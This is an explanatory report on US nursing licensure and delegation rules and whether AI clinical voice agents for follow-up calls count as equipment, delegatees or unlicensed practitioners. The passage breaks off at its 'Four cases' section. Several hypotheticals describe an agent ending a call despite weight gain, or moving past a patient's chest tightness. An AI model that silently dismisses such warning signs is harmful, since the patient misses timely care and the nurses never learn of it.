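# Nursing Delegation and Licensure Rules and the Deployment of AI Clinical Agents

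## Background on nursing licences and AI clinical agents

In the United States, state law determines who may work as a nurse, which tasks a nurse may delegate, and who is responsible for the result. Legislators wrote these laws assuming that people would do the work. Hospitals and clinics now give some of it to AI clinical agents, which talk with patients or take actions in their care with little or no human review of each step. These agents are software built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can hold a conversation.

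One such job is the follow-up call after a hospital stay. For example, an AI agent calls a patient with heart failure two days after she goes home. It asks what she weighed that morning, whether she is more breathless than when she left hospital, and whether she is taking her medicines. Then it either ends the call or transfers her to a nurse.

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs and fluid builds up, so a jump in weight over a few days or new trouble breathing can mean that a patient will soon need to return to hospital. *Design and architecture of a generative AI-supported nonphysician-delivered model for GDMT* (Navarese et al., 2026) attributes more than a million hospital admissions a year to acute heart failure. It gives a 23% risk that a recently discharged patient will die or return to hospital within six months. That risk is highest soon after discharge,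 which is a good reason to phone patients early.

Nurses have monitored patients by phone for years. DAIC (2023), a cardiology trade magazine, described a trial of 1,313 patients hospitalised for heart failure between 2011 and 2013 at six academic medical centres in California. Half received a scale, a blood-pressure monitor and an average of five phone calls over 180 days, in which nurses asked about weight, blood pressure, heart rate and unusual symptoms. Patients with abnormal answers got more calls. *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026) describes a small non-randomised pilot at one hospital in which software phoned 86 outpatients every week to collect symptoms and vital signs. When a call raised an alert, heart-failure nurses reviewed it and chose the response. Calls that raised no alert did not reach the nurses through this process.

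Medicare also sets a two-day deadline. Under *Transitional Care Management Services* (2025), guidance from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, a practitioner who bills for a month of support after discharge must reach the patient within two business days, in person or through "clinical staff". CMS defines clinical staff as someone who works under a practitioner's supervision and whom law, regulation and the facility's own policy allow to do the job, so the caller need not be an RN. Asked whether a medical assistant may make the first contact, the State of Michigan's *TCM Medicare FAQ* answers that any clinical staff may, if they can deal with the patient's condition and needs beyond booking an appointment. Noridian's *Transitional Care Management (TCM)*, guidance from one of the contractors that process Medicare claims, states that an electronic digital assistant "such as Alexa or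 Siri" does not count. A hospital could argue that a clinical voice agent differs from these household products. The rule concerns payment, so it doesn't prevent a hospital from having an agent make the call, but the hospital risks being unable to bill for it.

### Practice acts, boards and the Model Act

Nursing law governs whether the agent may make the call at all. Each state has a nurse practice act, the statute that defines nursing, requires a licence for it and creates a board of nursing. The board writes the detailed rules, sets standards for nursing schools, issues licences and disciplines licence holders. Nurses usually hold most of the board's seats, and members of the public hold some.

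The statutes differ from state to state, but they share a reference point in the Model Act, a template from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). NCSBN is a non-profit association of the nursing regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and four territories, and it also develops the national licensing exam, the NCLEX. The Model Act is not law, and a legislature can copy, rewrite or ignore it. It has blanks for the name of the state, the size of the board, the interval between renewals and the maximum fine.

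NCSBN's model nursing law matters even though it is not itself a statute, because the people who write it are largely the people who enforce the actual statutes. In a news release of 21 August 2026, NCSBN (2026) announced that its annual meeting in Chicago, on 19–21 August, had adopted a new revision, the first since 2021. The committee behind it had 20 members from 17 states, and the boards' own delegates vote on the result. No other document comes as close to a joint position of American nursing regulators on what the law should be.

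The text that NCSBN (2026) put before the delegates contains a new two-sentence article on "emerging technologies". It requires nurses to be competent with a new technology before bringing it into use and to ensure that its use is appropriate. Their duty to give competent care continues when the technology fails. The drafters chose broad language to guide boards, but the article covers only nurses who use a tool, not tools that talk to patients while no nurse is on the line.

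### What a licence permits

The Model Act defines a licence as the legal authority to practise that a board grants. New RNs and LPN/VNs must graduate from a programme that the board approves, pass the NCLEX, submit fingerprints for a criminal-record check and show the board that they are competent. They must show competence again at each renewal. A board can suspend a nurse's licence before any hearing if it finds probable cause that the nurse has broken the rules and that the nurse's continued practice would put others at imminent and serious risk.

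Under the Model Act, the board in the patient's state regulates the nursing, so a nurse who phones a patient across a state line needs authority to practise there. Many nurses get it through the Nurse Licensure Compact, an agreement between states. The compact lets an RN or LPN/VN practise in every participating state on one licence (Zhong, Spector and colleagues, *Advancing nursing regulation in the digital era*).

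Nursing staff fall into four groups, listed in the table from the broadest scope of practice (the acts that a licence permits) to the narrowest.

| Group | Legal standing | Assessing the patient | Planning care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced practice registered nurse (APRN), such as a nurse practitioner | RN licence plus graduate education, national certification and a further licence | Advanced assessment and diagnosis | Orders tests, prescribes |
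| Registered nurse (RN) | Licence | Assesses independently | Develops the plan and evaluates the results |
| Licensed practical or vocational nurse (LPN/VN) | Narrower licence; works under the direction of an RN, APRN or other suitable provider | Contributes to assessments in collaboration with others | Contributes; may plan care for stable or predictable patients |
| Nursing assistive personnel, such as nurse assistants and home health aides | No nursing licence | No authority of their own | Carry out tasks that a nurse delegates |

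The important boundary for the heart-failure call is assessment, which NCSBN defines as collecting, analysing and synthesising data to establish a baseline, plan care and respond to changes in the patient's condition. A nurse might well delegate the collection to a trained aide, who would read three questions from a list and write down the answers. Deciding that three extra pounds and slight breathlessness can wait until next week requires analysis. Of the staff who might plausibly make such a call, the RN is the most junior with authority to reach that conclusion on her own.

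Delegation links these levels. A nurse who delegates gives a competent person the authority to perform a specific task in a specific situation, but remains accountable for the outcome. Nurses learn a checklist for safe delegation called the five rights of delegation.

### What AI agents do today

Products sold to hospitals as AI for nursing are best sorted by how much they decide, which varies widely.

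Documentation is at the low end. In September 2026, Oracle opened its clinical AI agent to American nurses, two years after doctors got it. *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that nurses can search a patient's chart by voice and have the software write nursing summaries. A nurse can check a summary against the chart before relying on it, though this takes work. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical report for the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional night shift drawn from real nurses' experiences. The nurse encounters at least eight kinds of AI in twelve hours and spends part of the night looking for errors in charting summaries.

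Alerts go a step further, because they determine what a nurse looks at first. *Frailty-Based Remote Monitoring in Older Adults With Heart Failure* describes a programme in which about 568 older patients filled in a symptom questionnaire twice a week, sometimes with help from family or care staff. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, orange or red alert, using thresholds that clinicians could know in advance. Specialist nurses then phoned to confirm the symptoms and, where necessary, adjusted diuretics (drugs that clear excess fluid) under a protocol or referred the patient on. This kind of algorithm needs no language model and does not hold conversations, so it is more a forerunner of the AI clinical agent than an example of one.

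In scripted calls, the software speaks directly to the patient. At one cardiac service, a registered nurse used to phone every patient the day before a procedure to explain when to arrive and when to stop eating, and to ask about medicines, allergies, diabetes and fever. According to *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls*, a voice system took over the repetitive parts and made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients in six months, while clinicians still did the review and handled the difficult cases. Sofiya, the agent in *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling*, uses a language model to do similar work. It gives instructions, records medicines and allergies, and answers questions or redirects the patient to a nurse. Registered nurses monitored the transcripts. Calls after discharge have reached randomised trials. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) ran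 one, described in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, to find out whether automated education and support were feasible for people with an irregular heartbeat.

The agents with the most decision-making power are those that determine which patients reach a nurse. Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care* describes an agent that phones patients for a blood-pressure reading and escalates to a licensed nurse or medical assistant if the reading is high or the patient mentions dizziness, blurred vision or chest pain. The health system's average cost per reading fell by 88.7%, which largely explains the interest. UCSF's *Leveraging AI to Teach Systems-Based Practice* describes the call most similar to the heart-failure call. An agent phones patients at home after a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries,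 checks that they are taking their anti-clotting drugs, asks about complications, and passes worrying answers to the level of care it judges appropriate. The agent has a script, but its exact words vary between calls. Hippocratic AI and other companies sell voice agents for patient calls.

A scripted call can easily come to involve a decision about access. If a patient says "my chest feels a bit tight" and the agent moves on to the parking instructions, the agent has made such a decision, even if its designers call it something else.

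More ambitious systems are in development. The ADVOCATE programme at ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, aims to develop the first agent authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to give specialist heart-failure care around the clock. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) leads a consortium that will evaluate such agents, and the AI that supervises them, on tasks including monitoring and medication management.

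### How many nurses use AI

Estimates of how many nurses use AI range from about a third to more than three quarters, largely because the survey questions differed. The strictest question was whether they used it several times a day. The polling firm Ipsos asked clinicians this in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical information products. Of the nurses, 32% said yes, up from 16% a year before, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026). The sample of 355 clinicians included doctors, so the doubling is based on a small number of nurses. Twenter (2026), in *Nurses' daily AI use doubles*, gives the same 32% and names patient education, communication and administrative tasks as the main uses.

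Surveys that ask about AI use more loosely report higher figures. The *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026), from the hiring company Incredible Health, found that 44% of nurses were using AI at work, up from 15% in 2025. A survey of 118 countries by the publisher Elsevier, reported in TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*, found that 41% of its 692 nurses and 57% of its doctors used AI. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, more than three quarters of nurses reported some use in their daily work, but only about a tenth were heavy users.

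Unlike these sponsors, which all have something to sell to hospitals or nurses, the Census Bureau has no such interest, but its figures cover health care workers in general. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) reports that in the Bureau's March 2026 survey, about one in three health care workers had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41% of people in other occupations. Only about 10% of the people the Bureau approached responded. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) puts the share of all workers who have ever used AI on the job, for at least one of 11 listed tasks, at about 55%. Nurses' use is therefore rising fast, but from a level that nobody has reliably established.

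These surveys also count only nurses who use AI tools themselves, so they miss the calls that an agent makes in a nurse's place. A nurse could spend her shift taking patients whom an agent transfers to her and still truthfully say in every survey that she never uses AI.

### Where an agent fits

That nurse has little guidance if a transfer comes too late. Wells and Park found that employers often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. Their evidence is fairly thin: a 2024 nurses' union survey and a magazine article. But Zhong and colleagues, most of whom work for NCSBN and none of whom seems opposed to AI, also concluded in 2025 that nursing-specific guidelines were scarce in the United States.

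Guidance is missing, and the agent also fits poorly into the existing rules, which have room for three kinds of actor in a patient's care: a licensed person, a person who works under supervision, and a piece of equipment. The agent on the phone is not a licensed person. It cannot graduate from nursing school or give fingerprints, and it has no licence for a board to suspend. It resembles a supervised person, since it takes on a task that a nurse might give to an aide. But the Model Act refers to delegating to an "individual", and supervision under the Act includes periodically inspecting the task while someone performs it, which is difficult when the software makes hundreds of calls in a morning. Equipment is the easiest label to apply, and hospitals buy the agent much as they buy equipment. But the patient's bathroom scale only shows a number and leaves someone else to judge what it means,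 whereas the agent hears the number and judges it, and on calls that the agent ends, a nurse may never hear it.

Suppose the patient's weight had gone up, the agent ended the conversation anyway, and four days later she was back in hospital. The nurse on duty, the hospital that bought the agent and the company that built it can each blame another. Which of them should be held responsible depends on which kind of actor the agent is.

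## How delegation divides responsibility among nurse, helper and employer

Nursing regulators already split responsibility for work delegated to a human aide among the employer, the nurse and the aide, each of whom answers for a different part. *Delegation*, a textbook chapter from the Wisconsin Technical College System (WTCS), describes each part in turn. It draws on guidelines that the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) and the American Nurses Association issued jointly in 2019, for use where a state's practice act gives no specific guidance.

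The employer acts first, usually long before the shift. It appoints a nurse leader, who decides which nursing tasks staff may delegate, to whom and in what circumstances. The hospital's policy can be stricter than state law but not looser. The employer must also make sure that each aide has trained for a task and shown that she can do it. Each check covers a specific task, so an aide who has passed one on feeding patients with swallowing problems still needs another for changing a sterile dressing. The employer must tell nurses which checks each aide has passed.

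The nurse on duty then decides whether to delegate this task to this aide for this patient today. She considers how stable and predictable the patient's condition is, what training the aide has on record, and whether she will have time to supervise. If she has doubts, she does the task herself. In Texas, the Board of Nursing states that neither an employer nor a physician can compel an RN to delegate, although an employer's policies may restrict delegation. The Board reasons that the decision belongs to the RN because she is accountable for the delegation.

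The aide also decides whether to accept the task, and should refuse if she lacks the training or does the task too seldom to do it safely. Once she accepts, the nurse gives her instructions, stays available for questions, and takes the task back if the patient's condition changes. Afterwards the nurse follows up with the aide and the patient and evaluates the result. If the aide struggled, the nurse tells the nurse leader, who needs to deal with the problem before another nurse relies on the same aide.

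For the heart-failure call, the hospital would have put "follow-up call, collecting answers only" on its list of tasks and listened to the aide make a few practice calls. The nurse would review the patient's condition at discharge, then tell the aide to ask three specific questions and to report within the hour if the patient had gained three pounds or more.

### The Model Act's definitions

The Model Act, as NCSBN's members revised it in August 2026, defines the main terms as follows.

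| Term | Definition in the NCSBN text |
|---|---|
| Delegating | Giving a "competent individual" authority to do "a selected nursing task in a selected situation", while keeping accountability for the outcome |
| Delegatee | A licensed nurse or member of the nursing assistive personnel who receives a nursing responsibility from a licensed nurse, is "competent to perform it and verbally accepts the responsibility" |
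| Assigning | "Transferring responsibility and accountability between licensed nurses", based on their skills, qualifications and workload |
| Supervision | Guidance or oversight by a qualified nurse, with initial direction of the task and "periodic inspection of the actual act" of doing it |

A delegation applies only to the task and situation the nurse selected. Permission to take a patient's blood pressure on Monday does not authorize an aide to take it again on Tuesday, when the patient may be much sicker. A ward rule that aides take all the blood pressures establishes what nurses may delegate, but a nurse still has to decide whether to delegate for each patient.

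The phrase "competent to perform it" refers to the aide's actual competence, whatever the nurse believes. Read literally, it means that an aide who cannot do the task is not a delegatee, even if she accepted the task and the nurse honestly trusted her. The nurse has then passed a nursing task to someone with no authority to do it. A board would probably be lenient with a nurse who relied on a good training record, but the definition gives her no explicit defence. The Act also leaves unclear what competence means for an aide, since it defines the word only for nurses, as an ability to combine knowledge, skills, judgment and personal attributes in safe and ethical practice.

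An RN may delegate only what the other person has the skill and competence to do safely. The 2026 revision also gives competence more legal weight by moving this duty into the Act from the Model Rules, the companion template for a board's detailed regulations. In a state that copied the change, the duty would be part of the statute, which a board cannot amend on its own.

Because delegation requires that the aide "verbally accepts" the task, a nurse who writes a task next to an aide's name on the whiteboard and walks off has not yet delegated it. Having to accept aloud gives the aide a chance to say that she has never done the task before. According to WTCS, an aide who has accepted a task is accountable for doing it correctly and for documenting it accurately and on time. The Act does not settle whether tapping "accept" in a scheduling app would be enough.

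Assigning work transfers accountability for it, but delegating does not. If one RN assigns four patients to another for the night, the second RN answers for their care, whereas an RN who delegates a dressing change to an aide stays accountable for it. The definition limits assignment to licensed nurses, so a nurse cannot avoid accountability by calling the aide's dressing change an assignment. The drafters were not quite consistent, because their list of what APRNs may do still includes "assigning therapeutic measures to assistive personnel".

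Many nurses also learn a looser usage, in which they assign an aide's routine work and delegate only work beyond the aide's usual role. Feeding most patients would then be an assignment. Taking blood pressures is harder to classify, because many aides do it every day, yet WTCS uses routine vital signs as an example of delegation.

Taken literally, the definition of supervision requires the nurse to inspect the act itself. Reading the numbers in the chart at the end of a shift is not enough, and at some point she has to watch the helper put on the blood pressure cuff. She decides how often to do this, because the definition requires "periodic" inspection without setting a frequency.

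### The five rights of delegation

A nurse can go through the five rights in her head before and after she delegates. The rights overlap, and a single bad decision often violates more than one.

The right task is one that the aide's job description or the employer's policies cover. For example, a nurse on a short-staffed ward asks an aide to flush a patient's intravenous line. The aide has seen it done dozens of times and does it well, but the hospital has never approved the task for aides or trained her in it. The nurse has broken the rule even though the patient comes to no harm.

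The right circumstance means above all that the patient is stable, which can change after the nurse has delegated. Suppose a nurse sees a patient in good condition in the morning and asks an aide to help her walk to the bathroom after lunch. At one o'clock the aide reports that the patient is pale and dizzy. The nurse, busy elsewhere, tells the aide to go ahead, and the patient falls. The original decision to delegate was sound, and the aide did exactly what she should by reporting the symptoms. The nurse committed the breach by not reassessing the patient after that report.

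To ensure that the right person does the task, WTCS makes the nurse, the employer and the aide jointly responsible for making sure that the aide has the necessary skills. Its example is a patient who has trouble swallowing after a recent stroke. Feeding him is no longer routine, so the nurse should do it herself or delegate it to an aide with additional training. If the nurse sends an aide without that training, she puts him at risk of choking, even if the aide has years of experience with routine feeding.

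Right direction and communication requires the nurse to tell the aide which data to collect, how to collect them, when to report back, and anything particular to the patient, such as an arm from which nobody should draw blood. "Keep an eye on his urine output" leaves out nearly all of this. An aide who hears only that might measure it every four hours and chart a steady decline that the nurse doesn't see until the end of the shift, when the patient's kidneys are already failing. The aide is partly at fault if she was unsure and didn't ask, since communication has to go both ways.

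Right supervision and evaluation requires the nurse to monitor the task, be ready to step in, and check how the patient did. Texas expressly allows RNs to delegate finger-prick blood-sugar tests. If an aide does the test properly and gets a dangerously low result, but cannot find the nurse, who has gone to lunch without arranging cover, the delegation has still failed because the nurse was not available to step in.

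### What a nurse may not hand over

Nurses may not delegate some tasks, however skilled the helper. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Delegation Don'ts*, a poster for nurses who care for people living at home, lists assessments that call for an RN's judgment, intervention, referral or follow-up, writing the care plan, evaluating the patient's response, responsibility for health teaching, and several medication tasks. The rule it is based on, *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 225.13*, bars an aide from giving the first dose of a drug that is new to the patient, unless the RN records in the chart why she allowed it.

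Most of these prohibitions protect nursing judgment, for good reasons. One is that delegation depends on an assessment. *Delegation of Nursing Tasks by Registered Professional Nurses to Unlicensed Personnel* (2010), a flow chart from Texas's former department for aging and disability services (DADS), starts with whether the RN has assessed the patient's nursing needs. If the aide decided whether a patient was stable, she would be judging a condition that her own authority depends on.

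Judgment is also much harder to check than technique. An employer who watches an aide take ten blood pressures correctly can be fairly confident about the eleventh, but ten good decisions about breathless patients are weaker evidence that the next will be good, because the next patient may have a condition the aide has never seen. Nursing school and the licensing exam provide imperfect evidence that a nurse can handle unfamiliar cases, and an aide has completed neither. A nurse also cannot correct a judgment she never hears about. If an aide decides that a patient's new confusion is only tiredness and does not mention it, the chart will not show that the aide made a decision.

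Aides do use judgment. WTCS expects them to report unusual incidents and any concern about a patient's condition, which requires them to notice when something is odd. WTCS's *Delegation and Supervision* states, for example, that a nurse cannot delegate an assessment of a patient's skin to an aide but should want the aide to report signs of skin breakdown. An aide may therefore decide that the nurse ought to look at something. The rules leave the decision not to look, which is far more dangerous, to the nurse.

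Skill alone does not allow a helper to do work reserved for nurses. The Texas Board of Nursing treats both a paramedic working in a hospital emergency department and a nursing student with a paid job on a ward as unlicensed helpers when an RN delegates to them. If the student has learned to insert a urinary catheter, the RN can take this into account when deciding whether to delegate that task. But the student still can't carry out a nursing assessment, even if she got top marks in it.

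A helper may not pass a delegated task on to somebody else. If an aide is running late and asks a colleague to take a patient's blood pressure, the nurse's decision to delegate doesn't cover the colleague. The nurse matched the first aide's training to the patient and instructed that aide; she knows nothing about the colleague, who has not accepted the task from her. WTCS therefore tells an aide who cannot finish a task to inform the nurse immediately, since only a licensed nurse can decide whether someone else should do it. Without this rule, the nurse would be accountable for the work of a person she had not chosen.

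### How the rules differ between jurisdictions

The Model Act allows all licensed nurses, including LPN/VNs, to delegate to one another and to aides. In Texas, only RNs, including APRNs, may delegate, and only to unlicensed people. The state's board explains that a decision to delegate depends on a comprehensive assessment, which licensed vocational nurses are neither educated nor licensed to perform. They may still assign an aide routine tasks that need no delegation, and supervise that work.

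Massachusetts is more permissive. The Massachusetts Board of Registration in Nursing's *Registered Nurse and Licensed Practical Nurse* (2021) provides that a licensed practical nurse, within her education and experience, "may delegate nursing activities to unlicensed persons", and makes her fully responsible for the quality of the care she provides. A practical nurse in a Boston nursing home can therefore make a delegation decision that her counterpart in Houston has to leave to an RN.

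The Model Act and Texas also word accountability differently. Under the Model Act, the nurse remains accountable for the outcome. In Texas, an RN who lets an unlicensed helper do nursing work remains accountable for how well the helper carries out the task. These standards differ because a patient can do badly even when the task is performed perfectly, but they would probably lead to the same result in most disputes.

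Texas also has two sets of delegation rules. One covers hospitals, clinics and other acute settings, and it doesn't allow an RN to delegate giving any medicine. The other covers people living independently whose conditions are stable and predictable, and it allows an RN to delegate some medication tasks, including insulin injections under certain conditions. Under the second set, an RN must be available in person or by telecommunications while the aide performs the task, according to the Texas Administrative Code's *Delegation Criteria*.

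Patients at home can still fall under the stricter acute-care rules. The acute-care chapter of the Texas Board of Nursing's rulebook (2016) also applies to anyone with "an acute health condition that is unstable or unpredictable", which could easily describe a heart-failure patient two days out of hospital. The looser rules for independent living may soon change, since the board's *Proposed Rule Review* lists them among the chapters that it will readopt, amend or repeal under its 2026 review plan.

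These strict rules bind nurses, but care can be arranged in other ways. Texas physicians have broad powers to delegate under the medical board's rules, so a clinic that wants an aide to give medicines can have a physician delegate the task. An RN who supervises that aide must then verify that the aide is trained and can do the task safely, and must supervise her adequately. An RN who does this has met her obligations under her licence, though she must still step in if she sees something going wrong. The rules don't cover unpaid relatives, because Texas counts only paid helpers as unlicensed personnel. A daughter who takes her mother's blood pressure after a nurse has shown her how is therefore not a delegatee.

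The United Kingdom relies on general principles. The professional code of the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses across the UK, sets out three duties for delegation. Nurses must delegate only what is within the other person's competence and make sure that the person understands the instructions. They must provide adequate supervision and support. They must also confirm that the outcome meets the required standard. The code doesn't list forbidden tasks, so a UK nurse has more discretion than a nurse in Texas, but fewer fixed rules to cite if her employer presses her to delegate more than she thinks is safe. The duty to confirm the outcome is in one respect firmer than the American wording, because it requires the nurse to check the result.

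### One wrong reading, three causes

Suppose a hospital patient takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure, with an order to skip it if his systolic pressure is below 100. An RN asks an aide to measure his blood pressure before the morning dose. The aide records 112, but the true figure is 92. The nurse gives him the tablet, his pressure drops further, and he faints on the way to the bathroom and breaks his wrist. Who is responsible depends on why the reading was wrong.

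In the first variant, the aide was careless. A cuff too small for the arm gives a falsely high reading. She knew this, had passed the hospital's check in the spring and had the right cuff on the wall beside her, but she was behind schedule and grabbed the nearest one. She accepted the task, so she answers for doing it badly. She has no nursing licence, so any discipline will come mainly from her employer. The hospital may also have to compensate the patient, because American courts generally hold employers liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work.

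The nurse is more plausibly accountable for her own decisions than for everything that follows from them. WTCS defines accountability as being answerable for one's *own* choices, decisions and actions, measured against a standard. On this reading, she has to justify her decision to delegate and her supervision, and if she can, the aide remains responsible for the carelessness. If she were accountable for whatever followed, she would be to blame for the broken wrist even though she chose a stable patient and a trained aide and gave clear instructions. The Texas board notes that a nurse's rationale for delegating becomes important when something goes wrong, and it would hardly matter if she were to blame regardless. She might still have made a mistake of her own. If the man's last three readings had all been in the low nineties, she should have repeated the measurement after a sudden 112 before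 giving him the tablet.

In the second variant, the aide uses the correct cuff and does everything as she was taught, but the nurse knows that the man's heart has been beating fast and irregularly since dawn. Automatic cuffs can be unreliable when the heartbeat is irregular, and an experienced nurse would have checked the result by hand. The nurse is at fault because she delegated vital signs on an unstable patient. The aide is responsible for reporting what she saw, so she is at fault only if she failed to report something such as the man being grey and sweating.

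The nurse might reply that aides on her ward take every patient's blood pressure at six, regardless of condition. A court could well hold the hospital partly responsible for such a policy. But that argument would do little for her before the Texas Board of Nursing. Under a position statement the board last reviewed in January 2026, a nurse's duty to the patient supersedes any facility policy or physician's order. Because the protection against being forced to delegate means a nurse may always refuse, she will find it hard to argue that she had no choice.

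In the third variant, the patient is stable and the aide is careful, but she does not know that cuffs come in different sizes. A staffing agency sent her last week, and nobody at the hospital has watched her take a blood pressure. Most of the responsibility lies with the employer, which put her on the ward without checking that she could do the work. The aide had a duty to refuse tasks beyond her competence, but she could hardly refuse because of a gap in her knowledge that she was unaware of.

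The nurse's responsibility depends on what she could have found out. If the hospital's records showed a competence check that never took place, she relied on false information in good faith. If there was no record at all, she delegated without evidence that the aide was competent, and should have first watched the aide take a reading or taken it herself. The Texas board acknowledges that verifying competence and supervising are harder when the nurse and the aide have different employers, but it doesn't excuse the nurse from either.

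The board can discipline the nurse, however small her share of the fault, but it does not regulate hospitals or their policies. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Delegation Resource Packet* likewise states that the board has jurisdiction over registered nurses at agencies that provide care at home, but not over the agencies' delegation policies. To hold the hospital responsible for the check it never made, the patient would have to sue it or complain to a different regulator.

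## Whether software can be a delegatee, and who answers when it errs

When a human aide records a wrong blood pressure, the nurse, the employer and the aide each answer for a part of the error. If the hospital gives the aide's task to an AI clinical agent, the aide's part has to fall on someone else, or on nobody. The rules of delegation would settle much of this if software could be a delegatee. The argument that it cannot be one has two premises and a conclusion:

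1. A nurse delegates a task only when she gives it to a competent individual who accepts responsibility for it.
2. Software cannot accept responsibility, and nobody can discipline it.
3. So a nurse who hands a task to software has not delegated it.

If the conclusion is right, either the nurse is doing the task with a tool, or someone without authority is doing it.

### Whether a delegatee has to be a person

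The wording of the rules supports the argument. NCSBN's Model Act describes unlicensed helpers as "any personnel trained to function in a supportive role, regardless of title". In ordinary English, personnel are people, and all the Act's examples are human jobs, such as patient care technician and home health aide. A vendor's lawyer could still claim that the description fits an AI agent, since engineers have trained it, its role is supportive and its title doesn't matter. The Kentucky Administrative Regulations are plainer, defining the unlicensed helper as "an individual" who works in an assistant or subordinate role to the nurse.

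In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases held that an AI system cannot be an inventor, because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual" and the word means a human being. That ruling does not bind a state court interpreting the same word in a nurse practice act, but a judge would be unlikely to read the word more loosely where a patient's safety was at stake.

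A legislature could add "or software" to the definition of a delegatee, so the wording alone doesn't justify requiring a person. The requirement makes sense if a person's acceptance does something that software cannot do. An aide's spoken acceptance gives her a chance to refuse the task and makes her answerable for it.

Software can do part of this. Engineers can program an agent to decline patients outside the range they tested, such as those with an implanted heart pump or a strong accent that the speech recognition handles badly. The agent may decline more consistently than a new aide who is anxious to please. The hospital has to test whether it also declines in situations its designers did not foresee.

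An agent can say "I accept responsibility for this call", but that does not make it answerable, because nothing happens to it if the call goes badly. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, a study of critical care nurses' views, quotes a participant who concluded that nurses should not leave such decisions to AI because it would bear no responsibility.

Discipline serves to prevent the next error and to make someone explain to the patient why they acted as they did. One objection is that prevention is the main purpose, and that software is easier to correct than people. Dismissing a careless aide removes only that aide, while correcting an agent improves every later call, and the recordings preserve exactly what the patient said. This is a good objection as far as prevention goes, although a fault in an agent also repeats on every similar call until someone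 notices and corrects it. But a recording of what the agent did doesn't explain to the patient why anyone thought it safe to let the agent do it.

A vendor might offer to accept the responsibility. Its promise has some value because it can sign a contract, pay damages and lose customers. But a staffing agency makes similar promises, and the aide it sends still has to accept each task from the nurse. The vendor accepts thousands of calls in advance, without knowing anything about the individual patients. Its promise is also made to the hospital and doesn't involve the nurse.

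### An aide's work on an aide's conditions

The argument therefore holds as an account of the law, but it has an odd result. A hospital that gives the follow-up call to an aide must check that she can do it, and a nurse must instruct and supervise her. None of those conditions applies if the hospital gives the call to software and software is not a delegatee. The natural reply is that software doing an aide's work should meet the same conditions as an aide, whatever it is called.

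Boise State's *Determining AI's place in nursing with a delegation framework* (2024) describes a version of this reply. Four members of the university's nursing faculty applied the five rights of delegation to language models such as ChatGPT. Under their approach, a nurse asks whether the tool is right for the task, then checks that it did the task correctly. Jason Blomquist, one of the four, thought the framework's strength was that it requires supervision and closed-loop communication, in which the sender confirms that the message arrived and led to the right action.

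The four wrote for nursing teachers. A student who opens a chatbot chooses to use it and can read each answer before relying on it. A nurse whose hospital runs a phone agent may have no say in its use and no chance to read its answers first, which makes the supervision Blomquist valued much harder to provide.

If taken seriously, the reply is also stricter than vendors would like. An aide may not assess a patient or decide that new breathlessness can wait. An agent under the same limits could ask its three questions and pass on the answers, but a nurse would have to judge every one of them. That would remove much of these agents' commercial appeal, which is that they deal with the easy patients by themselves.

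Even a strict version leaves a gap in accountability. The aide who knowingly used the wrong cuff answered for her own carelessness. If an agent mishears 92 as 112, no aide can answer for the error, and applying the five rights to the software does not change that. The aide's share of the responsibility has to go to the nurse, the employer or the vendor, and how it is divided depends on how the law classifies the agent.

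### Equipment, delegatee or unlicensed practitioner

How a system is classified affects which evidence applies to it, as well as which laws. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, warns that terms such as "AI agent" cover everything from text generators to systems that carry out several steps unaided. Such multi-step systems can pass an error from one step to the next unless someone has designed and tested a way to catch it. A good result for a text generator is therefore weak evidence about an agent that acts on the text it generates.

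In law, there are three plausible classifications, with different consequences for each party.

| If the agent counts as | The nurse | The employer | The vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Must be competent to use it, notice malfunctions and act on what it shows | Selects and maintains it, and trains staff | Answers for defects and inadequate warnings |
| A delegatee | Chooses the patient, instructs, supervises and stays accountable for the outcome | Verifies competence for each task and tells nurses the result | Resembles a staffing agency and has no duties of its own under nursing law |
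| An unlicensed practitioner | Risks discipline if she knowingly helps | Risks a penalty for using someone without authority to practise | Risks a penalty or a court order for practising without a licence |

Hospitals and vendors have good reason to prefer classifying the software as equipment, because that category is familiar and gives nursing regulators little authority. Classifying it as a delegatee is worst for the nurse, because she would stay accountable for the outcome, as in any delegation, but with no second person to share the blame.

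If the agent is treated as an unlicensed practitioner, the legal risk falls on the companies. The Model Act forbids any "person" to practise nursing without a licence, to employ or contract with a person who lacks that authority, or to "aid or abet" either. Software is not a person, but state codes commonly define the word to include corporations, so a board could argue that the company practises nursing through its software. Under the Act a violation is a crime, the board may also impose a civil penalty for each offence, and a court can order the practice to stop. If each call were a separate offence, a company whose agent makes hundreds of calls in a morning could face a very large penalty.

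The board would first have to show that the calls counted as nursing practice. It would also be applying a law aimed at people who pose as nurses to a hospital that openly bought a product, and a judge might well prefer to leave that question to the legislature.

### Four cases

An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a rate the nurse sets, is clearly equipment. If the order is for 10 millilitres an hour and the nurse enters 100, the mistake is hers, though a confusing keypad could make the manufacturer partly responsible. If she enters 10 and the motor runs too fast, the manufacturer is responsible for the fault, and she is responsible only for failing to notice it when she should have. She has a fair chance of noticing because she can see the bag emptying and how the patient is doing.

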